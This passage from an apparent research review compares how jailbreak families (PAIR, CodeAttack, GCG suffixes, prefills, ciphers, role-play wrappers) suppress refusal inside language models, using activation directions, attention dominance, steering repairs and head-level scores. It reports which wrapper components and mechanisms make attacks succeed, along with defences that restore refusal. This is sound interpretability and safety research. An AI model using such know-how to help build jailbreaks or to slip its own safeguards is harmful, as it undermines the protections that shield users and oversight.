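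In discussing the layer profiles, Chua and colleagues describe PAIR's harmfulness signal as negative on both models, and the refusal signal on Qwen as weaker for every attack. Their description of the harmfulness signal conflicts with the projection plots. The profiles show cosine similarities instead of projections, but that cannot explain the conflict, because a cosine similarity always has the same sign as the corresponding projection. A different baseline or layer might explain it. Until someone resolves the conflict, the Qwen results are poor evidence for any account of PAIR.

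#### Does rewriting make the request milder?

The low harmfulness reading for PAIR on Llama may be partly correct. PAIR's rewriting model can change the wording freely as long as the target answers, and Chua and colleagues suggest that the results often resemble educational or safety-minded questions. Some rewrites may be milder than the original request, and in those cases it would be wrong to say that the attack stopped the model from detecting harm.

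In the main evaluation, a judge model rated answers from 1 to 5, apparently against the original harmful request. An answer rated 5 would still serve the original aim, however mild the rewritten question sounded. But an answer could earn a 2 for general or theoretical information, or a 3 for related content that fell short of the harmful purpose. The reported attack score converts the average rating to a scale from 0 to 1, so PAIR's score of 0.47 on Llama could reflect many partial successes. If the plotted prompts include partial successes, some of them may have drawn fairly harmless answers.

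Zhao and colleagues found similar evidence for persuasion, which also rewrites requests. They ran successful jailbreaks through Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to flag unsafe text. It flagged at least 97.8% of the GCG prompts, but only 0% of the persuasion prompts that worked on Llama-2, 6.8% on Llama-3 and 17.8% on Qwen2. Persuasive rewriting evidently removes much of the visible harm from the text. These figures do not show whether it also weakens the underlying aim. Human ratings of the original and rewritten requests would help settle this for both attacks.

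The harmfulness direction may also miss some kinds of harm. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied much more across risk categories than refusal directions did. On Qwen2, for example, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal direction. When they tried to make hateful and violent requests look harmless to the model, subtracting the matching harmfulness direction worked every time, while subtracting an average over all categories worked 52% of the time. If PAIR succeeds mostly on certain kinds of request, a general harmfulness direction could understate how strongly the model represents them as harmful.

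#### Why would the refusal signal stay high?

On Llama, PAIR prompts produce a low harmfulness signal and a high refusal signal. A milder request would explain the low harmfulness signal but not the high refusal signal. Zhao and colleagues found the same combination in harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses, but the model answers the PAIR prompts.

In some successful jailbreaks, the model may begin to refuse and then change course. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a persona attack in which the answer opened like a refusal and then gave the harmful content. A high refusal signal just before such an answer would correctly predict its opening, even though the attack succeeded. Reading the opening sentences of PAIR answers would show whether they follow this pattern.

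The measurement could also be misleading. Chua and colleagues chose layer 27 because harmfulness and refusal are easy to tell apart there, whereas Arditi and colleagues chose their direction by testing which candidate best controlled refusal. A difference between group averages at layer 27 may not control refusal in the same way, and the refusal signal could still weaken in the last few layers.

A single direction may also not capture all refusals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate refusal direction for each set of prompts it evaluates. It uses steering along those directions to test whether they are relevant to refusal, but does not claim that they mediate it. PAIR might leave one refusal-related direction active and suppress another.

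Some independent evidence suggests that a model can comply while its internal readings hardly change. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 400 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. The models began to answer new harmful requests, but the harmfulness score for those requests stayed almost the same, and the refusal representation gave similar results. This makes a successful attack with a high refusal signal less implausible, but it does not show how PAIR works, because fine-tuning changes the model's parameters and a prompt cannot.

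#### What happens when training changes the signals?

Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models so that harmfulness and refusal signals would rise together in the prompt, the answer or both, but they did not intervene on the signals of individual attacks. If the projections reveal how each attack works, training on the answer should work best against CodeAttack, since its harmfulness signal appears only in the answer.

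The table gives attack scores from 0 to 1, where lower is safer. All the trained versions learned to write explicit refusals. Training also penalised all of them, except the one with refusal training alone, for changing their behaviour on harmless requests.

| Training | PAIR, Llama | CodeAttack, Llama | PAIR, Qwen | CodeAttack, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.470 | 0.350 | 0.748 | 0.417 |
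| Refusal training alone | 0.047 | 0.455 | 0.157 | 0.505 |
| Refusal training with the penalty | 0.180 | 0.390 | 0.350 | 0.490 |
| Coupling in the prompt | 0.080 | 0.270 | 0.080 | 0.270 |
| Coupling in the answer | 0.110 | 0.220 | 0.210 | 0.330 |
| Coupling in both | 0.060 | 0.290 | 0.140 | 0.340 |

As predicted, coupling in the answer gave the lowest CodeAttack score on Llama, but coupling in the prompt worked better on Qwen. The differences are small for tests with 100 requests per attack.

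PAIR's lower scores are weak evidence for its place on the two axes, because refusal training alone reduced them about as much as coupling did on Llama, and almost as much on Qwen. Refusal training alone made CodeAttack more successful on both models, while every form of coupling made it less successful. Yet CodeAttack prompts stayed among the harmless requests on both axes even after training, so coupling must have helped in some way that the prompt projections do not capture.

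### Evidence from other families

*AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison of families, measuring seven kinds of attack on Llama-3.1 8B. This is a different group from the one that separated harmfulness from refusal. Their refusal direction is the difference between harmful requests that the model refused and harmful requests that it answered. Their harmfulness direction is the difference between harmful and harmless requests that the model answered. Both directions come from the last token of the input.

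Zero on the scale is the average for plain harmful requests that the model answered. Refused harmful requests average above zero on the refusal axis by construction. The table reverses the sign of the published harmfulness figures, so higher values mean more harmful.

| Input that the model answered | Type | Refusal | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | Role-play | −71.8 | 17.5 |
| AutoDAN | Optimised prompt | −74.8 | 17.4 |
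| GCG | Optimised suffix | −26.4 | 17.0 |
| Cipher | Cipher | −72.2 | 12.8 |
| Jailbroken | Disguised request | −63.8 | 15.4 |
| Multilingual | Low-resource languages | −68.9 | 14.7 |
| ReNeLLM | Disguised request | −65.1 | 25.6 |
| XSTest | Harmless | −40.7 | −18.4 |
| OKTest | Harmless | −45.6 | −15.0 |
| AlpacaEval | Harmless | −51.0 | −6.0 |

All seven attacks have low refusal values, which supports the unified view. Six have lower values than ordinary harmless requests. GCG's value is higher than that of any harmless set but well below that of the refused requests, so it is consistent with the unified view. But it shows that an attack can succeed without lowering the signal to the level of harmless requests. These values are averages over successful prompts, and they do not compare each attack with the same request asked plainly.

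All seven attacks also stay on the harmful side of the other axis, which is hard to reconcile with the CodeAttack result. Zhao, Guo and colleagues group ReNeLLM with attacks that disguise requests using methods such as code, ciphers and LaTeX, and it has the highest harmfulness value of all. Chua and colleagues found almost no harmfulness signal for CodeAttack in the same model. The two groups studied different attacks, but they also used different directions and read them at different tokens. It is therefore too strong to conclude that code attacks hide the harm until both attacks have been measured in the same way.

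The *AdaSteer* defence pushes activations towards refusal, and pushes harder the further a prompt lies on the compliant side. With this defence, Llama and Qwen2.5 7B resisted all seven jailbreak families more often. Llama's resistance rose from 0% to 82% against the cipher attack and from 30% to 100% against AutoDAN. Gemma-2 9B resisted six families more often, but its resistance to GCG fell from 90% to 86%.

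The refusal push accounted for most of this. Without it, average resistance on Llama was 39.6%, compared with 91.9% for the full method. The full method also moves harmless requests back towards compliance. When Zhao, Guo and colleagues removed that part, the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that Llama answered fell from about 98% to 74%. Stopping an attack with a refusal push does not prove that the attack worked by weakening refusal, just as stopping one by subtracting jailbreak vectors does not.

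*TERM* (2026) tests a defence that does not target the refusal direction, and computes that direction only afterwards to analyse the defence's effects. On Llama-3.1 8B, the defence moved GCG prompts towards refusal and harmless XSTest prompts away from it, and both shifts were still visible in the final layer. The defence also blocked more jailbreaks and caused fewer needless refusals. It therefore restored the refusal signal for GCG prompts without being designed to, although the analysis does not show that the signal caused the improvement.

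These studies do not establish whether persuasion can succeed while the refusal signal remains high, though there is good reason to think it sometimes stops a request from registering as harmful. Zhao, Guo and colleagues did not include persuasion, and Zhao and colleagues describe its effect mainly in terms of harmfulness. Chua and colleagues tested how often a persuasion attack succeeded but did not project its prompts onto either direction.

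*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) gives evidence that ciphers cause an earlier failure. Frank taught three models a letter-substitution cipher through examples in the prompt, then gave them sensitive requests in that cipher. The internal signal that normally distinguishes sensitive requests from harmless ones fell by 66% in Qwen3 8B, 88% in Phi-4-mini and 70% in Gemma-2 2B. Qwen received requests about political topics it is trained to censor, while the other two models received harmful requests.

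Restoring part of the signal brought back some refusals in Phi. Frank copied the activation of one attention head from the readable version of each request into the enciphered version. An automated check then labelled 58 of 120 answers as refusals, up from none. The same kind of intervention produced no refusals in Qwen, but Qwen had refused only 9 of the 120 readable requests, so there were few refusals to restore.

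The models mostly decoded the ciphers or treated them as puzzles, and seldom refused. The experiment therefore explains how a cipher can avoid triggering refusal better than it explains how an attacker gets a harmful answer. It also suggests that the low refusal values for ciphers in *AdaSteer* could have a different cause from those for suffixes. Models usually still represent a prompt with a GCG suffix as harmful, but an enciphered request may never produce the signal that leads to refusal.

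## Do attack families act at different layers and token positions?

Most successful jailbreaks that researchers have measured lower the refusal signal, but the failure that causes this could occur at different points in the model. Researchers have looked for where it occurs in three families: optimised suffixes, prefills and role-play. Prefills clearly act at a later token position than suffixes and role-play. Suffixes and role-play both change activations at the assistant-start position, and there is little good evidence that they do so at different layers.

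*GUARD-SLM* (2026) compares harmless requests, plain harmful requests and nine categories of optimised jailbreak. For each layer, it plots the activation at the last token using t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. Jailbreaks are visible in every layer, including the earliest. But a signature at a layer does not show that the attack works there, and only an intervention can locate the step that makes it succeed.

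### Optimised suffixes

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied GCG, mainly on Gemma2-2B, which has 26 layers. They generated 1,200 suffixes, each tuned on a single harmful request, and tested them on 741 harmful requests. Most suffixes succeeded on more than 2% of the 741 requests, and the strongest on 20% to 60%. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this success rate the suffix's universality.

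A suffix can influence the answer only if later tokens attend to it, either the template tokens at the assistant-start position or the tokens of the answer itself. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention to the suffix from one of these groups at a time. Nearly every attack failed when the template tokens were blocked, while blocking the answer tokens stopped attacks only occasionally.

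They then ran the test in reverse. They took 300 pairs of attacks, each with one failed and one successful attempt at the same request, and copied the attention updates at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. Extending the patch to the first few tokens of the answer increased the effect slightly. Both tests suggest that the assistant-start position matters, but they don't show which layers matter because they changed all the layers at once.

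#### Does the suffix do more than produce an agreeable opening?

The GCG search favors suffixes that make the model begin its response with an agreeable phrase, and a prefill supplies such a phrase directly. If a suffix did nothing else, GCG and prefill would put the model in the same internal state.

Two results count against this. First, prefill attacks succeeded more often with GCG suffixes than with a meaningless suffix, even though the opening was already in place. Second, when Ben-Tov and colleagues supplied the opening and blocked the template tokens' attention to the suffix, more than 60% of the attacks still failed for most suffixes. The suffix evidently changes something at the assistant-start position that an agreeable opening alone does not. This fits what Xie and colleagues found, which is that training on harmful openings protected Llama-3 8B far better against prefill attacks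 than against GCG.

#### The dominance score

To see how the suffix affects individual layers, Ben-Tov and colleagues divided the attention update at the last template token into the parts contributed by each earlier token. The dominance score of a group of tokens is the share of the update that comes from that group:

$$D_T^{(l)} = \frac{\left(\sum_{i \in T} y_i^{(l)}\right) \cdot y^{(l)}}{\lVert y^{(l)} \rVert^2}$$

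Here *y* is the whole attention update at layer *l*, *yᵢ* is the part that token *i* contributes through all attention heads, and *T* is a group of tokens such as the suffix or the request. The scores of all tokens add up to 1.

Suppose, in two dimensions, that the suffix contributes (3, 3) and the request contributes (1, −1), so the update is (4, 2). The suffix scores (3 × 4 + 3 × 2) / 20 = 0.9, and the request scores (1 × 4 − 1 × 2) / 20 = 0.1. The template token still attends to the request, but almost all of what attention adds to the token comes from the suffix.

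In one example with a real harmful request, the request's influence faded gradually after layer 7, and the GCG suffix dominated after layer 15. A meaningless suffix did not dominate. The layer numbers come from a single pair of prompts, so they are only a rough guide.

Ben-Tov and colleagues ran a broader comparison on 30 harmful requests, averaging dominance scores over the upper half of the layers. They compared GCG suffixes with random text, irrelevant sentences, formatting instructions, demands for a harmless opening, and demands that the model agree and cooperate, which are a simple handwritten jailbreak. GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of any other kind.

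This is a difference of degree, because handwritten jailbreaks also strongly dominated the template tokens. Starting from them gave GCG searches higher initial dominance. The comparison also included only handwritten text placed after the request, not personas or scenarios that surround it, so it cannot show that role-play works without taking over attention.

Suffixes with higher dominance tended to work on more requests. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between dominance and universality reached 0.55 at layer 20 (1 would be a perfect match). It was highest in layers 18 to 21 and absent in the first and last layers. The relationship persisted when Ben-Tov and colleagues measured dominance only in attacks that the model refused, so it does not simply reflect compliance.

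They also tested whether reducing the suffix's influence stops the attack. For each prompt, they ranked the contributions from the user's message to the template tokens by attention weight and reduced the top 1% to a tenth of their size. GCG's success rate fell from 60% to 9.3% on Gemma2-2B, 16.3% on Qwen2.5 1.5B and 23.7% on Llama-3.1 8B. MMLU scores fell by at most one percentage point.

These experiments give a causal account of a stage that precedes the fall in the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues had seen attention shift from the request to a suffix but did not test whether this caused the attack to succeed. How the takeover leads to compliance remains unclear. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much the suffix contributes, but not which directions it strengthens or what the MLPs do with the result.

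### Prefills

A prefill cannot change activations at the assistant-start position, so any change it makes must be in the answer. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) looked for the site of this change mainly in Qwen2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers. Prefilling a short agreeable opening cut the model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 3%.

The model's recognition of harm still had some influence on whether it refused. With a weaker opening, it refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered the rest. A harmfulness probe at the last prompt token predicted somewhat better than chance which requests it would refuse, while request length and the number of alarming words did not.

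#### Where does restoring the harm signal help?

Kwon trained the probe to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then added its direction to the activations at layer 12 while the model processed the forced opening and wrote the next 18 tokens. If the failure occurs within this stretch, restoring the signal there should bring back refusal.

| Where Kwon added the harm direction | Requests refused |
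|---|---|
| Nowhere | 3% |
| The whole stretch | 41% |
| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Start of the answer only | 9% |

The first half is the forced opening plus about the first seven tokens the model wrote. In another test, adding the direction only to the model's own tokens restored refusal in at most 3% of cases, so the edit has to include the forced words. Extending it to the next few tokens makes it much more effective.

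Part of this effect is not specific to harm. In a related test at the same layer, the harm direction restored refusal in 48% of cases, compared with an average of 14% for random directions of the same size, one of which reached 60%.

A restored refusal can be misleading. In a cruder intervention, Kwon replaced the activation at the start of the answer with the average activation for harmful requests, and at several layers the model then refused every time. The average for harmless requests had the same effect, because the replacement interrupted the forced answer and the model defaulted to refusing, regardless of what the replacement represented.

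A more specific edit worked better. Kwon measured the average difference between the model's activations when it refused plain requests and when it complied under the attack. Adding this difference to the first half of the stretch restored refusal for 74% of new requests, while adding a random vector of the same size restored it for none. The edit raised refusals of harmless requests only from 12% to 18%. On Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from a different family, the same procedure restored refusal in 69% of cases.

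#### Is the prefill attacking refusal at all?

The forced opening still affects the answer after the model starts writing. When Kwon blocked the model's first nine tokens from attending to it, refusals rose from 3% to 24%, and the share of answers with harmful instructions fell from 51% to 18%. Removing an equal amount of attention to other prompt tokens had almost no effect, and neither did blocking attention to the opening later in the answer. The test cannot show how the attack begins, because the model computes its first token from the activation at the last forced word.

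Kwon then repeated the test on the base version of Qwen2.5 1.5B. A base model has no trained refusal to defeat, but it can still continue a harmful answer. Blocking attention to the forced opening reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. In the 7B base model, blocking reduced harmful content from 68% to 30%.

Prefills therefore seem to work in large part because language models tend to continue the text they are given. A prefill may move the model past the position where refusal normally forms and give it an answer to continue, without needing to switch off refusal. That would distinguish it from a GCG suffix, which has to change what happens at the assistant-start position.

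Safety training still plays some part. When blocking attention made the compliant continuation less likely, 24% of the lost probability went to refusal words in the chat model, compared with 3% in the base model.

The result is less clear in Qwen2.5 7B, a larger chat model, which still refused 24% of requests under the attack. Blocking attention to the opening eliminated harmful content but did not raise the refusal rate. The most detailed tests cover only Qwen2.5 1.5B and Phi-3-mini, so it is unclear how far the account applies to models with more extensive safety training.

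#### A projection can reflect the words at that position

At the first measured position of the answer, the projection onto the harm direction averaged 2.80 when the model was about to refuse and 0.22 under the attack. This looks like a direct measurement of the attack erasing the harm signal.

Kwon checked this by forcing harmless openings onto the same harmful requests. An opening that introduced a fun fact lowered the projection to −0.82, and one that promised a poem lowered it to −0.11. Harmless openings lowered the projection more than the attack did. The projection reflects the content of the text at that position, so it cannot measure how strongly the attack has displaced a decision to refuse.

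The model also refused at most 7% of requests with these harmless openings, so the control does not fully separate the effect of the words from the absence of refusal. The control still makes the fall from 2.80 to 0.22 poor evidence of how a prefill works. Other comparisons at positions where the words differ have the same problem, including those that Chua and colleagues made during the answers to DAN, PAIR and CodeAttack prompts. Comparisons at the template tokens avoid it because those tokens are the same across prompts.

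### Role-play

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) wrote four prompt wrappers that present a harmful request as part of a professional task: an academic threat analysis, a military briefing, a security exercise and a historical case study. On the AdvBench requests, the wrappers reduced the average refusal rate from 87.9% to 5.9% for Llama-3.1 8B, from 52.7% to 4.2% for Gemma-2 9B, from 96.5% to 5.7% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 99.4% to 0% for Qwen3 14B.

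#### Matched pairs

A wrapper's extra text can change activations whether or not the request is harmful. This was a weakness of the jailbreak vectors that Ball and colleagues compared. Chowdhury and colleagues reduced the problem by writing a harmless counterpart for each harmful request, with the same topic, grammatical form and requested output. They put both versions into the same wrapper and measured the difference between them.

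They kept only pairs whose harmful version the model refused when asked plainly. For these pairs, they averaged the activations for harmful and harmless requests and subtracted one average from the other, first without the wrapper and then with it:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}}^{\text{plain}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}^{\text{plain}} \qquad\qquad \delta = \mu_{\text{harmful}}^{\text{wrapped}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}^{\text{wrapped}}$$

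They then calculated how much of the plain difference *r* survives in the wrapped difference *δ*:

$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

A score of 1 means the difference is as strong as before along its original direction, and 0 means none of it remains along that direction. The score is called harmfulness retention at the request tokens and refusal transfer at the assistant-start position. Both use the same formula, so the two names reflect an interpretation of what the activations represent at each position.

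The table gives averages over the last quarter of the layers. "Lost" means the model stopped refusing when Chowdhury and colleagues added the wrapper, and "kept" means it still refused. Qwen3 has no figures for kept refusals because it never refused a wrapped request.

| Model and benchmark | Retention, refusal lost | Retention, refusal kept | Transfer, refusal lost | Transfer, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
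| Llama-3.1 8B, AdvBench | 0.803 | 0.834 | 0.141 | 0.297 |
| Gemma-2 9B, AdvBench | 0.802 | 0.739 | 0.114 | 0.263 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AdvBench | 0.746 | 0.735 | 0.094 | 0.303 |
| Qwen3 14B, AdvBench | 0.756 | – | 0.067 | – |
| Llama-3.1 8B, HarmBench | 0.851 | 0.853 | 0.253 | 0.403 |
| Gemma-2 9B, HarmBench | 0.827 | 0.766 | 0.165 | 0.349 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HarmBench | 0.794 | 0.756 | 0.180 | 0.358 |
| Qwen3 14B, HarmBench | 0.876 | – | 0.091 | – |

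The models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones at the request itself, but the distinction had largely disappeared by the assistant-start position. Chowdhury and colleagues call this pattern safety-relay attenuation. It agrees with the strong harmfulness signal and weak refusal signal that Chua and colleagues found for DAN.

Retention is similar whether the attack succeeds or fails, but transfer is consistently lower when it succeeds, as the unified view predicts. Even when the models still refused, though, transfer was only about 0.26 to 0.40, so a model can lose well over half of the difference that transfer measures and still refuse.

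Some wrappers produced very few refusals to compare. On AdvBench, for example, Llama refused 4 of 457 requests in the academic wrapper. The gap in transfer remained when Chowdhury and colleagues left out every wrapper with fewer than 20 refusals.

Part of the contrast between the two positions arises because text after the request cannot affect the request's own tokens. The part of a wrapper that follows the request therefore could not have reduced retention there, but the persona and part of the scenario come before the request and could have. The plain prompts for Llama and the Qwen models also had a short system message that the wrapped prompts lacked. Gemma had no system message in either condition and showed the same pattern, so the missing message is unlikely to explain the pattern entirely.

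#### Eight combinations of three components

Chowdhury and colleagues divided each wrapper into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions about the task and the form of the answer. They call the closing instructions a "suffix", but these are ordinary sentences, unrelated to GCG suffixes. They tested all eight combinations of these parts, including the bare request. The figures below are averages over Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, both benchmarks and all four wrappers.

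| Text around the request | Harmful answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Closing instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and closing instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

Each component had little effect alone. Adding a scenario to a bare request raised the rate of harmful answers by 5.4 percentage points, but adding it to a request that already had the closing instructions raised the rate by 39.4 points. Adding the persona to the other two components raised it by 14.4 points, the smallest increase from any third component.

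Combining the persona with the scenario reduced refusals as much as combining the scenario with the closing instructions, but the rate of harmful answers was 15 points lower. The closing instructions may therefore help shape the answer as well as prevent a refusal.

These comparisons depend on a language model to judge the answers. In the version of the experiment that also included Qwen3, the judge marked about 16% of its labels as uncertain. Even if all of those labels were wrong in the least favourable way, the scenario and the closing instructions would each still increase harmful answers when added to the other, but the finding that they reinforce each other could disappear.

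#### Repairing the assistant-start position

To test whether the lost difference matters, Chowdhury and colleagues added it back for harmful requests that the wrapper had stopped the model from refusing. The repair vector is *r* − *δ*, the plain difference minus the wrapped one, and they added it at the assistant-start tokens in one layer at a time.

The table gives each model's highest refusal rate across all layers and strengths tested. Ranges span the wrappers, and layer numbers start at 0.

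| Model | Layers in model | AdvBench | HarmBench | Best layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 32 | 100% | 100% | 10–11 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 42 | 92.3–100% | 75.7–94.4% | 17–19, and 28 for one wrapper |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 71.1–100% | 72.2–100% | 13–17 |

The results for Qwen3, which has 40 layers, varied much more. On AdvBench, repair raised refusals by 100 points for the historical wrapper and 99.2 points for the security exercise, but only 0.2 points for the military briefing. On HarmBench, it raised them by 100 points for the historical wrapper and 26.5 points for the academic one.

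The reverse intervention, which removed the harmful–harmless difference from plain requests, prevented most refusals in the other three models. But on AdvBench it reduced Qwen3's refusals by at most 6.4 points, so its refusals evidently depend less on this one difference.

The repair figures overstate how reliable the method is, because they come from the best of many settings and each vector was tested on the same requests used to build it. They do show that changes at the assistant-start position can reverse the attack but, as with subtracting jailbreak vectors, reversing the attack does not show how it works.

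#### Reversing one component at a time

For a second set of edits, Chowdhury and colleagues chose the settings on one set of requests and measured the effect on another. They calculated how each component shifts the average activation at the assistant-start position, then moved the activations back without changing the prompt. The table shows the percentage-point change in harmful answers, averaged over two wrappers and two separately edited layers.

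| Component reversed | Other components in the prompt | Llama-3.1 8B | Gemma-2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Closing instructions | −54.5 | −71.7 | −36.5 | −13.2 |
| Closing instructions | Scenario | −29.4 | −33.1 | −10.9 | −35.0 |
| Scenario | Persona, closing instructions | −14.1 | −68.1 | −10.1 | +0.4 |
| Closing instructions | Persona, scenario | +1.6 | −10.4 | −4.1 | +2.6 |
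| Persona | Scenario, closing instructions | −3.7 | −16.1 | +0.5 | +0.2 |

Without a persona, undoing the effect of either remaining component reduced harmful answers in all four models. With a persona, the same kind of edit usually reduced them much less, except for the scenario in Gemma. The components seem to support the attack in partly interchangeable ways, so it can still work when the effect of one is undone.

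These edits were not selective, because reversing the scenario's effect without a persona also raised refusals of the harmless counterparts, by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. The test was also not entirely independent, since Chowdhury and colleagues had used 230 of the 258 test pairs in earlier analyses of the same attacks.

To find smaller sites in Llama, they also copied outputs at the assistant-start position from a prompt without a component into the same prompt with it. For the scenario, copying the outputs of three attention heads in layer 15 reduced harmful answers by 56.2 points. For the closing instructions, copying the MLP output in layer 10 reduced them by 33.3 points, and copying the outputs of three heads in layer 12 reduced them by 29.5 points. Adding the scenario's head outputs to a prompt without a scenario increased harmful answers by 20.5 points, so these heads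 account for only part of the scenario's effect.

Two parts of a single role-play prompt can thus act through different layers of the same model. A layer difference between GCG and role-play would not by itself show that they work through separate mechanisms unless it were larger or more consistent than the differences within each family.

### Can the sites be compared?

Token positions are easier to compare than layers. In any model, a prefill has to act after the assistant-start position. Ben-Tov and colleagues compared several routes for GCG and found that the one into the assistant-start position mattered most. Chowdhury and colleagues showed that edits at that position can control the outcome of role-play attacks, but they did not test edits elsewhere.

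The layer numbers don't establish that GCG acts later than role-play, because they come from different measurements on different models. For GCG, the dominance of suffixes is most closely related to their universality at layer 20 of 26 in Gemma2-2B, more than three-quarters of the way through. For role-play, repair usually worked best at layers 17 to 19 of 42 in Gemma-2 9B, less than halfway through. An edit can influence every layer after it, so the most effective layer for restoring refusal may come well before the one where the attack's effect is strongest.

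Kwon's use of layer 12 for prefill is even weaker evidence of where that attack acts. Layer 12 was the best of four layers in an early sweep, and Kwon kept it for most later tests. In that sweep, the harm direction restored refusal in 40% of cases at layer 8, 3% at layer 10, 70% at layer 12 and 23% at layer 14. Because the results varied so much between nearby layers, testing a slightly different set could have suggested a different site.

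Adjacent layers can also give very different results in the role-play experiments. Reversing the scenario's effect in Llama reduced harmful answers to military prompts by 31 points at layer 12 and by 91.1 points at layer 13. For the security exercise, the reductions were 24.8 and 70.9 points. A gap of a few layers between two studies therefore does not establish a difference between attack families.

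Even if attack families were shown to act at different sites, the difference could reflect two stages of one process. A GCG suffix takes over the attention updates at the assistant-start position and reduces the influence of the request. If less information about the request reaches that position, harmful and harmless requests should look more alike there, which is what low refusal transfer means. Role-play could produce the same result by drawing attention to the persona, scenario or closing instructions. Attention takeover would then be an earlier sign of the same failure that safety-relay attenuation shows later.

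GCG and prefill attacks begin differently but may similarly overlap at a later step. A successful GCG attack usually produces an agreeable opening, and the rest of the answer may then depend on that opening, as it does after a prefill.

It is hard to test whether one site depends on another, even within a single attack. Chowdhury and colleagues tried this for the two sites in Llama that respond to the closing instructions. On 32 requests, changing the MLP in layer 10 reduced the rate of harmful answers by 40.6 percentage points, changing the heads in layer 12 reduced it by 34.4, and changing both reduced it by 53.1. The combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects. They found no sign that this was because the MLP acted partly through the heads, since changing the MLP reduced harmful answers just as much when they held the heads at their original outputs.

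The same approach could test whether GCG and role-play share a processing stage. Both studies include Llama-3.1 8B, so researchers could calculate dominance scores for role-play wrappers and refusal transfer for GCG prompts in that model. They could also test whether the attention suppression that stops GCG stops role-play too. If it restored refusal without making the model refuse harmless requests, that would be good evidence that both attacks depend on taking attention away from the request. If role-play still worked, the resemblance at the assistant-start position would probably have a different cause in each family.

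## Do attack families disable the same attention heads and circuits?

So far, there is no good evidence that every attack family depends on disabling the same heads. It is fairest to compare families on the same model with the same measurements, so that differences in model or method can't explain the results. Two groups have done this for individual attention heads. One found that seven attacks affect the same two heads to very different degrees. The other found that suppressing a small group of early heads is enough to stop refusal, but did not report results for each attack.

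### Two heads under seven attacks

*JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) ran seven attacks on five models and concluded that jailbreaks strengthen components that favour agreement and weaken those that favour refusal. *JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues), apparently a later version of the same study, reports separate scores for each attack, which readers can use to check that conclusion.

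They first trained probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then decoded the direction that the probes had learned into words. In Llama-2 7B, one end of the direction corresponded to "Sure" and the other to "Sorry". They scored each attention head and MLP layer by how much its output favoured the refusal word over the agreeable one:

$$s_c(x) = F_c(x)\cdot u_{\text{refusal}} - F_c(x)\cdot u_{\text{agreement}}$$

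Here *F_c(x)* is the output of component *c* for prompt *x*, and each *u* is the vector the model uses to turn an activation into a score for that word.

In Llama-2 7B, a head in layer 21 contributed most to refusing plain harmful requests, and a head in layer 26 contributed most to agreeing to harmless ones. He et al. found a similar pair in each of the other models and measured both heads under every attack. DeepInception asks for stories nested several layers deep. ReNeLLM rewrites the request and places it inside a task such as completing a table, while CodeChameleon encrypts it and presents it as a programming problem. AutoDAN and GPTFuzz use evolutionary search to vary persona and scenario prompts.

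In the table, 1 is the agreement head's average level for harmless requests or the refusal head's average level for plain harmful ones.

| Input | Agreement head, Llama-2 7B | Refusal head, Llama-2 7B | Agreement head, Llama-3 8B | Refusal head, Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | 1.00 | −0.08 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Plain harmful request | −0.02 | 1.00 | −0.34 | 1.00 |
| GCG | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
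| PAIR | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| DeepInception | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| ReNeLLM | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| CodeChameleon | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| AutoDAN | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| GPTFuzz | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.87 |

The agreement head was more active under every attack than for plain harmful requests in all five models, although the increase for AutoDAN on Llama-2 7B was tiny. The effect on the refusal head was less consistent. In 8 of the 35 combinations of attack and model, its activity stayed within about 2% of its level for plain harmful requests, even though He and colleagues write that every attack suppresses it.

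In both of these Llama models, GCG and PAIR strongly activate the agreement head and do little to the refusal head. DeepInception, ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon activate the agreement head and considerably weaken the refusal head. AutoDAN barely affects the agreement head and weakens the refusal head by about a fifth. These internal signatures are distinct, but they don't match the usual attack families, since GCG's optimised suffix and PAIR's semantic rewrite produce almost the same scores. The signatures also depend on the model, as ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon leave the refusal head at full strength in Vicuna 7B.

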